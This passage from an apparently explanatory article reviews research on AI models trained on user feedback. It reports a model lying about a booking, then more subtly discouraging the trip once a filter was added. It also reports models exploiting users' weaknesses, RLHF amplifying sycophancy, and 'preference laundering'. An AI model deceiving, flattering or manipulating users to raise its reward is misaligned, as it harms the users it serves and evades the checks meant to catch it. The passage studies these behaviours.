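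Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the model went from lying about the booking to more subtly putting the user off the trip.

In most of these results, the model exploits users' existing weaknesses rather than changing their values. The therapy and political conversations lasted one turn, so a later change in the user could not increase the model's reward. The closest match to a DR-MDP is the two-turn advice task, where a user who tries the harmful activity enjoys it and then rates the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps,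 but training was unstable and the harm didn't increase significantly. The experiments therefore confirm that short horizons don't prevent manipulation, but they don't test the theorem about long horizons.

Some evidence comes from real products. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites a 2025 account in which OpenAI blamed a decline in its model's behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. The paper proves that training on preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's highest-rated answers. It proposes choosing the policy closest to the one training would normally produce, among those no more sycophantic than the original model. Like constrained real-time reward, this limits influence relative to a baseline. It restricts only sycophancy, so it leaves more room for useful advice but wouldn't necessarily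 stop a model from talking users out of a booking.

Two other papers from 2026 disagree about what the target should be. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for models that learn each user's own preferences, but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually instils its own objectives in the user and then appears to serve the user's wishes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) objects that a personalised assistant still aims at the preferences it currently infers, even though people and societies change. It extends the analysis from one user to a population and studies how the strength of alignment interacts with social networks, differences between people and changes in their environment.

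*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that designers measure and govern how AI systems shape preferences, instead of matching existing ones. Such measurements would reveal the influence on Bob and Diana, which a click count does not. Designers would still need a baseline for comparison, and even doing nothing can be hard to define for a news feed that has to show something. They would also have to decide which changes to allow.
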